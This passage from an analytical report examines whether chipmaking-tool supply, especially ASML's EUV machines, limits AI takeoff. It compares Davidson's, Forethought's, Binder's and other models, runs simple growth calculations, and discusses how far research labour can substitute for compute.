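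| ASML's July plans, then 30% more each year | 865 | 245 | 125 |
| The same, with every machine 50% faster | 865 | 370 | 185 |

ASML's larger delivery plans would raise the 2030 ceiling by only about 15 gigawatts if output stays at 110 machines a year from 2028, because most of the machines in use in 2030 were already in Patel's count. Every ten extra machines a year from 2028 would add about nine gigawatts. The light source could add over 100 gigawatts, but only if ASML could fit it to nearly all existing machines. Patel says older machines can take some upgrades, so the result is probably between the two cases in the table. AI's share of the machines matters more than either change, because raising it from half to all doubles the ceiling in every row.

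### Growth of the installed base

Davidson's 22% is a growth rate for chip production, so the comparable figure is the growth in the total number of EUV machines in use. On Patel's path, annual production of EUV machines rises by only 9% a year between 2026 and 2030, but the number in use grows by an average of 21% a year.

| Path | Growth of yearly output, 2026–30 | Growth of installed base in 2026 | Growth of installed base in 2030 | Average for 2025–30 | Average as an instantaneous rate |
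|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 9% a year | 25% | 17% | 21% a year | 19% |
| ASML's July plans, then 110 a year | 14% a year | 24% | 17% | 22% a year | 20% |
| ASML's July plans, then 30% more each year | 30% a year | 24% | 27% | 26% a year | 23% |

The growth rates in the last column can be compared directly with Davidson's 22%, and all three are close to it. Starting with 250 or 300 machines instead of 275 changes the averages by one or two percentage points. If every machine also became 50% faster by 2030, annual growth in EUV capacity would be about eight points higher, or 28% on the middle path. That is still well below the 40% that would have surprised Davidson.

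The match is closer than expected, given that none of the evidence behind Davidson's number concerned toolmakers. The stock of EUV machines can also grow at Davidson's rate without the sudden jump in tool output that the rate seemed to require. Chipmakers have used these machines in large numbers only since about 2020, so the base is still small and each year's deliveries add about a quarter to it.

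The advantage disappears as the base grows. If output stays at 110 machines a year, the base of 755 machines grows by less than 15% in 2031. For the base to keep growing by 25% a year, ASML would have to deliver about 190 machines in 2031 and 460 in 2035, even if chipmakers retired no old ones. Davidson's rate looks easy to reach for a takeoff in the late 2020s and much harder for one in the mid-2030s.

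Chip production may also grow more slowly than EUV capacity. Newer processes tend to use EUV for more layers. If the average wafer needed 20% more EUV passes by 2030, annual growth in wafer output would be almost four percentage points lower than growth in capacity. Fabs also need buildings and other tools, and their owners may not want to expand as fast as ASML could supply machines.

### Capacity plans are poor limits

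ASML's output can fall far short of its planned capacity. Its previous expansion plan, made in 2022 after the Covid-era boom, was to be able to make 90 EUV machines in 2025, but it sold about half that many that year. This estimate is based on ASML's forecast for 2026, when it expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines and increase EUV revenue by over 45%. That implies it sold about 45 machines in 2025 if the average price stays the same in 2026, or about 49 if the price rises by 10%.

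A forecaster who used the 2022 plan as an estimate of supply would therefore have counted almost twice as many new machines for 2025 as chipmakers received. Weak demand is the most likely reason for the gap, since van Gerven says ASML could activate the extra capacity when needed. But the capacity was not fully ready when demand returned. ASML now has to cut testing and take space from research to reach 85 machines in 2027, and will pass 90 only in 2028, about three years later than planned.

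Forecasts of AI's physical limits have erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 based much of its analysis on companies' expansion plans and industry projections. Its central estimate was that the electricity supply for American data centres would grow 15% a year, from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Epoch acknowledged that this estimate was probably too low because it used projections of actual growth to judge what was feasible. The estimate implies adding roughly eight gigawatts a year over about six years, while Patel expected about 20 to be added in 2026 alone.

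Epoch AI's forecast for chips also looks low so far. Like Dean, Epoch AI expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the main limits. It used manufacturers' plans and expected gains in chip efficiency to estimate that a single training run in 2030 could use the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

The forecast assumed that one company could gather only 10–40% of the world's supply, so its central figure implies a world stock of 250 million to one billion. To reach that range by the end of 2030 from the 8.5 million in Dean's table for 2024, the stock would have to grow 1.8- to 2.2-fold a year. The actual stock tripled in 2025. One fast year does not refute a forecast for 2030, particularly one with such a wide range, but chip production did grow faster than suppliers had planned.

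Patel gives two different kinds of reason why ASML doesn't double or triple its investment. He says that the company and its suppliers haven't tried, because they don't believe demand will be so high, and that expansion takes a long time once they do try. Only the second is a physical limit, since the first can change within months, as it did between March and October 2026.

Lead times show roughly how far ahead a count of machines can be trusted. Delivery takes more than a year after an order, and customers had booked nearly all of the 2027 machines by July 2026, so a forecast for 2027 cannot be far too low. ASML is still revising its plans for 2028. For 2030, a forecaster has to guess how much ASML and its suppliers will invest over the next few years, much as Davidson had to guess a growth rate.

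An error in that guess has little effect at first. If ASML's output grows by 30% a year after 2028 instead of staying at 110 machines, the installed base is only about 15% larger at the end of 2030, but 2.3 times as large by the end of 2035.

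## Models in which AI speeds up chip and tool production

Forecasters who count lithography machines assume that people at ASML and its suppliers will keep doing the work. If AI took over much of it, the world might make tools and chips faster, and the extra chips could run more AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this feedback loop, among other subjects. Unlike Davidson's 2023 model, it considers AI that expands chip production directly.

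### Better software, better chips and more chips

Forethought distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

- Software: AI improves training algorithms, data and other methods that need no new hardware.
- Chip technology: AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which leads to better chips from the same number of factories.
- Chip production: AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and also mine and transport the raw materials.

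Toolmaking is split between chip technology, which includes ASML's research, and chip production, which includes the assembly of its machines. Even within chip technology, a better EUV machine takes much longer to bring benefits than a new Nvidia design that existing fabs can print.

| | Work that AI would automate | Delay before AI benefits | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
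|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Hardware research | Many months, to adapt fabs and print new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | All work in building and running fabs | Years, to build new fabs | 80% | 5 |

The delays are based on current practice, and the figure for fabs matches the construction times TSMC reports. The probabilities are judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first because the work is entirely digital, and chip production last because it involves many kinds of physical work. By then the other two loops would already be running, and Forethought gives a 90% chance that all three together accelerate.

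Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, calculated a ceiling for chip production from the energy chips use. They estimated that AI chips consumed 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would allow chip production to grow about 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine. Even the Earth-based ceiling is 18 doublings away, so it matters little for how a takeoff begins.

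### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A feedback loop can add to growth without making it speed up indefinitely. Growth keeps accelerating only if each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Forethought tests this using r, the number of times output doubles when inputs double. If all output goes back into the process as input, each doubling of inputs takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. Growth therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

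For software, Forethought uses an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If r is 1.2 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last. For chip technology, past data give an r of about 5, close to the figure in Davidson's 2023 model. The true value is probably lower, because those data include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking. Chips are also approaching physical limits.

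Forethought has no comparable historical estimate for chip production and relies on a general argument. If robots can build everything that robots need, twice as many robots will build twice as many machines, so r is exactly 1 and the doubling time is constant. Any improvement in robot technology pushes r above 1. Scarce raw materials lower it, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument requires every input to grow together. If even one essential part, such as the optics in an EUV machine, cannot keep up, doubling the number of robots will not double the number of tools.

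The chip industry's history is a reason for caution. *Considerations on Transformative AI and Explosive Growth* points out that the industry has used better hardware to improve its own production for decades, and has grown faster than the world economy but not explosively. AI could break this pattern if it can replace the engineers and technicians whose numbers better chips alone could not increase. Nobody seems to have measured whether it would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists empirically estimating the acceleration condition in a model with economic feedback as a task for further research.

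### AI-directed workers, then robots

AI could raise physical output before robots are good enough to replace people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) therefore divides the growth of physical production into stages:

| Stage | Growth claimed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | A one-time rise of about tenfold | Productivity gaps between workers and between firms |
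| Robots replace human workers | Doubling about once a year at first | The value of factories compared with what they produce, and the payback time of a robot |
| Very small machines build things atom by atom | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast rats and fruit flies reproduce |

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time. AI would also improve factory processes and coordinate large projects. Forethought allows for output to double because workers are more productive, triple because firms are better run, and double again because people move from office jobs into manual work, and it rounds the combined increase to tenfold. If this took three years, output would double about every 11 months and then stop growing.

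This estimate probably doesn't apply to chipmaking tools. The factor of three comes from raising average firms to the level of the best, and ASML has no better competitor to learn from. Former office workers also could not quickly take over the craft work on its optics, even with good instructions.

The gap between firms may also be much smaller than Forethought assumes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He judges that AI could close only about a third of the spread in productivity, because the rest reflects location, pricing strategy and measurement error. The resulting gain would be roughly 10%, compared with Forethought's 200%.

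Forethought makes two estimates of how quickly physical capital could reproduce itself in the robot stage. The first is based on American manufacturers, whose physical capital is worth about two years of the value they add. They would need about two years to reproduce it if they made nothing else, though better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The second is based on a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years because the robots would also need new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would make the engineering nearly free.

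A doubling time of one year is an instantaneous growth rate of 69%, about three times Davidson's 22% for chip production. Forethought expects the first doublings to take longer in practice, "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* finds that yearly robot production doubles about every three years, and projects no large departure from that trend until new factories open. It also finds that one component, the high-precision gearbox, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current level.

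Later robot doublings could be faster if production gets cheaper with experience. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed the same curve, and the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Forethought gives a range of one to five doublings for each halving of cost, based on industries such as chemicals and energy. None of these figures is for chipmaking tools.

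The claim about doubling times of days or weeks concerns a distant limit. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times. Fruit flies have brains and can reproduce that fast, but Forethought concedes that general-purpose chips might take longer to make than a fly's brain.

### Binder's test of the one-year figure

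*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The calculation combines US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns, then adds the cost of robots and computing. With equipment in heavy use, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, output doubles in 1.2 years. If factories never stop, it doubles in nine months.

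Reaching that pace takes time because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026) uses electricity production to measure the size of the economy, and finds that it would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. In Part 3, Binder assumes the automated economy can drop offices, use cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and return to older methods that need more labour and less capital. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

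These results are better evidence about steel and machinery than about chips. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, and each detailed industry is assigned the average of its group. Chip fabs therefore appear to need no more capital per dollar of output than electronics makers in general, although they are among the most expensive factories in the world. The tables also describe American production in 2017. Binder's transition model requires all additional production to come from domestic factories, but no American factory assembles complete EUV machines. Older methods cannot help much either, because Binder lets only the 2017 economy supply robots and computing hardware.

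In the comments on Part 1, one reader suggested that cutting-edge chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producing more in parallel can compensate for long lead times. But he had not studied chips in detail and accepted that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in the tables. The reader still thought a bottleneck might appear after several doublings. Another reader asked whether the problem was specific to EUV, since production of less advanced chips might expand much faster.

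Binder's summary article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow the economy. This helps answer whether factories can multiply, but chip production matters in its own right for AI takeoff. Steel output could double every year while a shortage of EUV machines held back the growth of computing power.

### How a fixed delay limits growth

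Suppose that doubling the number of chipmaking tools takes 36 months, and that work on the next doubling can begin only when the last batch of tools is running. Half of the 36 months goes to design, planning and analysis, which AI can speed up, and the other half to building, installing and testing machines, which it can't. If design, planning and analysis get twice as fast after each doubling, the next four doublings take 27, 22.5, 20.3 and 19.1 months. Each is shorter than the last, but none can take less than 18 months, half the original time.

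The limit is less strict if factories can start new batches before the last one is finished. Part 3 includes a small model of this case, in which all output becomes new equipment after a delay. The growth rate g then satisfies:

g = a × e^(−g × L)

Here a is the amount of new equipment each unit of equipment makes in a year, and L is the delay in years before the new equipment starts work. The table shows the equation's results for a = 0.8, which is close to Binder's growth rate for an automated economy without delays, and for equipment three times as productive.

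| Delay | Doubling time at a = 0.8 | Doubling time at a = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 13 months |
| 4 years | 31 months | 19 months |

Tripling the productivity of equipment cuts the doubling time by two-thirds if there is no delay, but by only about 40% if there is a two-year delay. Parallel production can make the doubling time shorter than the delay, as in the last two rows, but the gains keep shrinking.

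A forecast of fast chip production therefore depends heavily on how far AI can shorten the delay. Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and administration and completes physical work as fast as anyone has shown to be possible. He also cuts the time needed to bring heavy industrial plants, including fabs, into operation by about a factor of three. His delays include the time things take to build but not the time orders spend in a queue, because a queue isn't a physical limit. This distinction is sensible for EUV machines, but it means he has to justify separately the assumption that the toolmaker will have enough factory space and parts.

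Forethought argues that the slowest part of the process need not set the pace of progress, because AI would automate the fast parts first and the resulting progress would help it shorten the slow ones. In its "rapid" scenario, software alone improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI greatly reduces the delays in making chips. In its "gradual" scenario, software improvements cannot sustain acceleration on their own, and progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024. In an appendix, Forethought acknowledges that the delays grow longer further back in the supply chain. For example, automating the final assembly of a fab brings benefits sooner than automating the machines that make the machines that make EUV tools.

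### The case against a large speed-up

The most detailed case against a large speedup is *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. The engineer concludes that AI able to do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20–30% over the next two to three years. Advanced-chip capacity would then grow by 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%, and total chip capacity by 8.4–9.1% instead of 7%.

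| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Speed-up allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and planning | Fab layout, logistics and engineering | Little, since most of the work is digital | 100- to 1,000-fold for engineering |
| Tool development and supply | Design and planning at ASML and its suppliers | Making precision parts, then assembly and testing | No figure, but not dramatic |
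| Fab construction | Schedules and coordination | Concrete, steel and installation | 3–6 months out of 18–38 |
| Process tuning | Finding defects and choosing settings | Test wafers that take months to finish | No figure, out of a usual 1–2 years |
| Production | Maintenance and repairs | Machines that already run automatically | Less than 1% more output, even with reliable robots |
| Total | | | A growth rate 20–30% higher |

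Design gets the largest speed-up but contributes little to the total, because most of the remaining work happens in factories. The engineer considers only how many chips the world can make and treats designing better chips as a separate source of progress.

The engineer estimates that each EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation at the fab. Even if AI did all of ASML's planning, ASML's suppliers would need time to expand production of specialised parts.

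The speedup is clearer for fab construction. Saving three to six months shortens construction by 8% to 33%, depending on how long the fab would otherwise take to build. But concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and builders cannot install equipment until the structure is ready.

The argument about process tuning draws most directly on the engineer's own work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day, and its sensors may miss others. AI could analyse each result faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed. If one run takes four months, three runs in a row take a year even if the analysis is instant.

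Robots add little because advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically. People mainly maintain and repair the machines, and a fab would test robots for months before trusting them with that work. Technicians are scarce, but the engineer expects better training to ease the shortage, since basic courses take only 8–10 weeks.

The total is weaker evidence than the account of the individual stages, because the engineer doesn't calculate it from them and calls it "ultimately a guess" based on experience and reading. An AI model also did much of the research and drafting, although the engineer reviewed every line. The post carries the host forum's notice against work that relies heavily on language models.

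The total also looks too low compared with the engineer's own examples. Growth of 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14% gives only 8–11% more capacity after three years. The engineer expects yield, the share of chips that work, to be one of the areas where AI helps most. Raising yield from 70%, the post's example figure, to 80% would by itself give 14% more working chips from the same tools.

### More from existing tools, and more work in parallel

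Higher yield and faster operation could both raise chip output before toolmakers deliver anything new. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that AI typically raises equipment throughput by 3–5%. A 5% gain, combined with a rise in yield from 70% to 90%, would increase output by 35%, equivalent to a little over two years of 14% annual growth.

These gains are limited because yield cannot exceed 100%, and chipmakers are already pursuing them. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes intense pressure to get more from existing EUV lines because new machines are scarce, so fabs may have made some of the easiest improvements before more capable AI arrives. Still, a one-time gain of a third would matter in a takeoff that lasted only a year or two.

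Process tuning may also come to need fewer test wafers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, Joseph Ervin of the toolmaker Lam Research describes "digital twins", or computer simulations of the production process, as a way to improve yield in mass production. According to the article, they can also shorten the time a fab takes to raise yield to a profitable level. This only partly answers the engineer, who doubts that any simulation could capture every interaction between steps, but AI could save time even with an imperfect simulation. If it could rule out enough bad settings to need two test runs instead of three, tuning would take eight months instead of 12.

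Fabs could also test many settings at once, which suits AI that can plan and analyse thousands of experiments. The extra test wafers would take up tools that could otherwise make products for sale, reducing output somewhat in the short run. Parallel testing also cannot help when the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the last one.

The case for parallel work is stronger for tool supply. A five-month assembly time delays the first additional machine, but it doesn't limit how many machines ASML can assemble at once. With enough space, parts and trained staff, ASML could deliver 200 machines a year without assembling any of them faster. The engineer's evidence on assembly times therefore supports a delay before growth picks up more than it supports a limit on eventual output. The delay could still be long, because suppliers would first have to expand, and some would need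 new machines of their own.

The growth rates in the post may also be out of date. Under ASML's July 2026 plans, the number of EUV machines in use grows by about 24% in 2026. Even after allowing for the extra EUV steps in newer chips, that is faster than the engineer thought possible with AI's help. Heavy investment alone may have increased growth by more than the post assumes AI could. If AI still raised the growth rate by 20–30%, it would go from 24% to about 29–31% a year.

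### Disagreements about facts and about AI's abilities

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and companies could settle them with data they already have. Binder assumes that an advanced wafer takes 90 days to make and that AI could cut this to 30. Kazunari Ishimaru, in a conference abstract on faster chip manufacturing, puts the current time at nearly six months, which the same threefold cut would reduce to about two. Ishimaru proposes to shorten production with tools that process wafers one at a time instead of in batches, but this would require different equipment. Yields, the productivity gap between plants, and the time suppliers need to double their output are also questions of fact, though chipmakers keep much of the evidence secret.

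Other disagreements arise because the engineer and Forethought assume different kinds of AI. The engineer considers AI that works like fast office workers, treats capable robots as an unlikely addition, and looks mainly at the next two or three years. Forethought's high growth rates require AI that can do all the physical work of making chips, which it expects only after AI has automated software and hardware research. The engineer could be right about the first few years of AI-assisted chipmaking and Forethought about a later period.

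The two sides disagree most about whether AI could find ways around today's physical steps. The engineer names several developments that would justify a change of view, including accurate simulation of yields, a new kind of lithography that bypasses EUV, and concrete that reaches full strength in hours, but sees no plausible route to any of them. Forethought expects AI that far surpasses human researchers to shorten many delays that look fixed today, but does not specify how it would do so for EUV machines.

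The engineer would also reconsider if AI helped ASML increase production from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML plans about 110 for 2028. If it delivered 200 that year, the number of machines in use would grow by 47%, compared with 26% under the current plan. The 47% growth would exceed the top of Davidson's range but fall well short of doubling in a year.

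## What changes when tool supply grows slowly, quickly or with AI's help

The five cases differ in what can grow and how fast, and chipmaking tools do not appear in most of them.

| Case | What grows | Rate or cost | Delay | Are tools explicit? | Can AI speed up supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | World spending on chips | 22% a year (instantaneous) after wake-up | None for more chips, one year for better designs | No | Only by making the whole economy grow faster |
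| AI Futures Project | The leading developer's compute | About 2-fold in 2030, falling to 1.25-fold by 2058 | None beyond the dates in the path | No | No |
| GATE | The world's compute stock | No set rate, but doubling the stock in a year costs 10 times the normal price per unit | None beyond the one-year step | No | No, though AI raises the money available and improves chips |
| Counts of lithography machines | EUV machines in use | 21–26% a year to 2030 | More than a year from order to delivery, then months of installation | Yes | No |
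| AI speeds up chip production | Factories, robots and chips | From a growth rate 20–30% higher to a doubling about once a year | Months to years, which AI might shorten | Partly | Yes |

One calculation can show how much these differences matter.

### Three paths from the same starting point

Suppose that fabs have 100 tools, toolmakers have been delivering 20 a year, and no tools retire. Deliveries then follow one of three paths:

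- Slow: deliveries stay at 20 a year.
- Fast: deliveries grow by 30% a year, starting with 26 in the first year. ASML plans this rate for 2027.
- AI-assisted: deliveries grow by 30% a year for two years and then double every year, as they might if AI and robots took over much of the work.

To convert tool supply into compute, we assume that each tool adds one unit of compute a year, starting the year after its delivery, to an initial stock of 300 units. We also assume that chips neither improve nor wear out, that the share used for AI stays constant, and that memory, packaging and electricity keep up with chip production.

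| | Slow | Fast | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools after 3 years (and chip output in the next year) | 160 | 204 | 227 |
| Tools after 5 years | 200 | 335 | 633 |
| Tools after 7 years | 240 | 557 | 2,255 |
| Compute stock after 3 years | 660 | 686 | 686 |
| Compute stock after 5 years | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,276 |
| Compute stock after 7 years | 1,420 | 1,917 | 3,083 |

The tool figures suggest that how fast tool supply grows makes little difference in a takeoff of about three years but a great deal in one of five years or more. The compute figures support the three-year claim, since the faster paths have only 4% more compute than the slow one by then.

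After five years, the AI-assisted path has more than three times as many tools as the slow path but a compute stock only 28% larger, because most of the extra tools are too new to have made many chips. By year seven, the compute stock is 2.2 times as large as on the slow path.

### When the rule fails

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It gives the compute stock as a multiple of the stock on the slow path.

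| Assumption | Fast, 3 years | Fast, 5 years | AI-assisted, 5 years | AI-assisted, 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 2.2 |
| 5 deliveries a year per 100 tools at the start | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 40 deliveries a year per 100 tools at the start | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 2.8 |
| 30% of compute drops out each year | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 3.3 |
| Each year's chips are 1.6 times as good as the last | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 3.6 |
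| Toolmakers need two years before deliveries can grow | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.2 |

The three-year result holds in every row. The five-year result depends heavily on the starting ratio of deliveries to machines in use and on how soon toolmakers can expand. For EUV machines, that ratio is close to the original assumption, with about 24 deliveries in 2026 for every 100 machines already in use. For an older kind of tool with a large installed base, even very fast growth in deliveries would take longer to noticeably increase the total in use.

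Chip supply can be important in a short takeoff in two situations. In the first, AI gets more chips out of existing tools. If better yield and faster operation immediately raised chip output by 35%, the slow path would have 19% more compute after three years and about 25% more after five. The five-year gain is almost as large as the gain from AI-assisted toolmaking, and it requires no additional tools.

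In the second case, toolmakers start expanding before takeoff begins. The years in the table count from when the paths separate, which could be long before AI does much of the work humans do. If a three-year takeoff began in year four, compute would grow 1.7-fold during it on the slow path, 2.2-fold on the fast path and 3.4-fold on the AI-assisted path. ASML's decisions in 2026 could therefore matter a good deal for a short takeoff in the early 2030s, but decisions made during that takeoff would come too late to affect it.

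### Effects on each model's results

No modeller has published a run with these three paths. The estimates below come from applying the paths to simplified versions of the models, so they are inferences except where a publication is named.

Davidson's toy model leaves out AI automation. When the three paths replace the 22% growth in chip production, takeoff takes about 8.4 years on the slow path, 7.3 on the fast path and 6.2 on the AI-assisted path. If the largest training run draws on the accumulated stock of chips instead of the year's output, the range narrows to 6.7–7.5 years.

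Automation would shrink these differences further by shortening takeoff. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work, which is far enough away that tool growth before wake-up could matter more than growth after it. A difference of ten percentage points in the instantaneous growth rate, kept up for 15 years, changes the number of chips 4.5-fold.

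The AI Futures Project's results would change only if the forecasters changed their compute path by hand. Even then, a change in tool deliveries starting now would have almost no effect on an automated coder that arrives in 2028, because compute on the three paths differs by about 1% after two years. Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives a larger effect for later milestones. If AI's time horizon keeps pace with compute, AI-assisted toolmaking would lengthen the horizon by 28% (about a third of a doubling) after five years and by slightly more than one doubling after seven.

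GATE's planner needs roughly 100 times the starting compute stock to finish training fully capable AI within a year. If chip quality stayed constant, the stock would take about 50 years to grow that much on the slow path, 18 on the fast path and 11 on the AI-assisted path. If each year's chips were 1.6 times as good as the last, it would take about nine, eight and seven years. Tool growth looks far less important when chips improve, because the slow path then takes only about two years longer than the AI-assisted one. That gap would be wider if each new generation of chips needed new machines.

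Because economic growth in GATE depends on automation, slower tool growth would delay the economic acceleration but not necessarily make it smaller. Potlogea and Ho note that GATE cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without much more hardware or economic growth. Tool supply would matter least in that case. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by roughly 1,000%.

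The number of lithography machines directly affects how many AIs can run, though it doesn't predict the date of full automation or the rate of economic growth. If each AI needs a fixed amount of compute, the number of AIs is proportional to the compute stock, so after seven years 2.2 times as many AIs could run on the AI-assisted path as on the slow one. This matters even if software makes AI very capable in a few months.

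The most dramatic published results come from models in which AI speeds up chip production. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the simulation reaches a singularity, a point at which growth becomes unlimited in the equations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives five to 20 years for feedback loops other than software, compared with a few months for software alone. A few months is far too short for tool supply to make a large difference, but five to 20 years is long enough.

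### Can research labour replace compute?

How much tool supply matters therefore depends largely on whether software progress can keep accelerating without many more chips. AI research needs labour to think of ideas and write code, and compute to test the ideas. AI can multiply the labour quickly. If labour can substitute for compute, software progress could accelerate on existing chips, but if the two have to grow together, researchers will soon have more ideas than they can test.

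The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is zero, more labour is useless without more compute. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit. When σ is above 1, extra labour can keep raising output even if compute stays fixed. The table shows the effect of multiplying labour while compute stays constant, assuming both start with equal weight.

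| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The difference between 1 and 2.58 has a modest effect when labour increases tenfold. Even the smaller difference between 0.5 and 1 matters when labour increases a thousandfold, because research becomes twice as fast at 0.5 and 32 times as fast at 1.

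Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at this rate:

Improvement in A per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines compute and labour. λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. φ sets how past progress affects further progress, and θ is a constant. If σ is above 1, software progress can become explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is possible according to earlier studies. If σ is below 1, explosive progress requires φ alone to be greater than 1. A constant number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

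The main method measures how the companies' compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It rose steeply, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that companies can readily substitute one for the other. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest models, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Counting experiments instead of raw compute gives a σ of –0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

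The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the version that counts experiments, this assumption implies a constant number of large experiments, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The data also end before AI did much of the research, so the estimates cover only human labour.

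*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies when AI labour can substitute for human labour and explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Favourable results from such a model would show that AI can replace researchers, but a software-only takeoff also needs enough compute.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

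*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes another approach. It asks how useful each improvement in AI has to be to researchers for software progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

Return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive.

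The paper roughly estimates the actual gain in productivity at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points, though the fourfold figure is probably too high. On this evidence, acceleration would fade unless compute or staff kept growing. But the gain per point appears to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the gain from the latest models.

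The gains from better algorithms may also depend on compute in a way that the threshold ignores. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses, finds that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm gives no benefit until developers have enough chips to use it, and AI capability stops improving soon after compute stops growing. However, the pattern may exist because developers expected their training runs to keep growing and so looked for algorithms that suit large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. Past data cannot show how many such methods exist, because developers have had little need to find them.

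### METR's assessment of Anthropic

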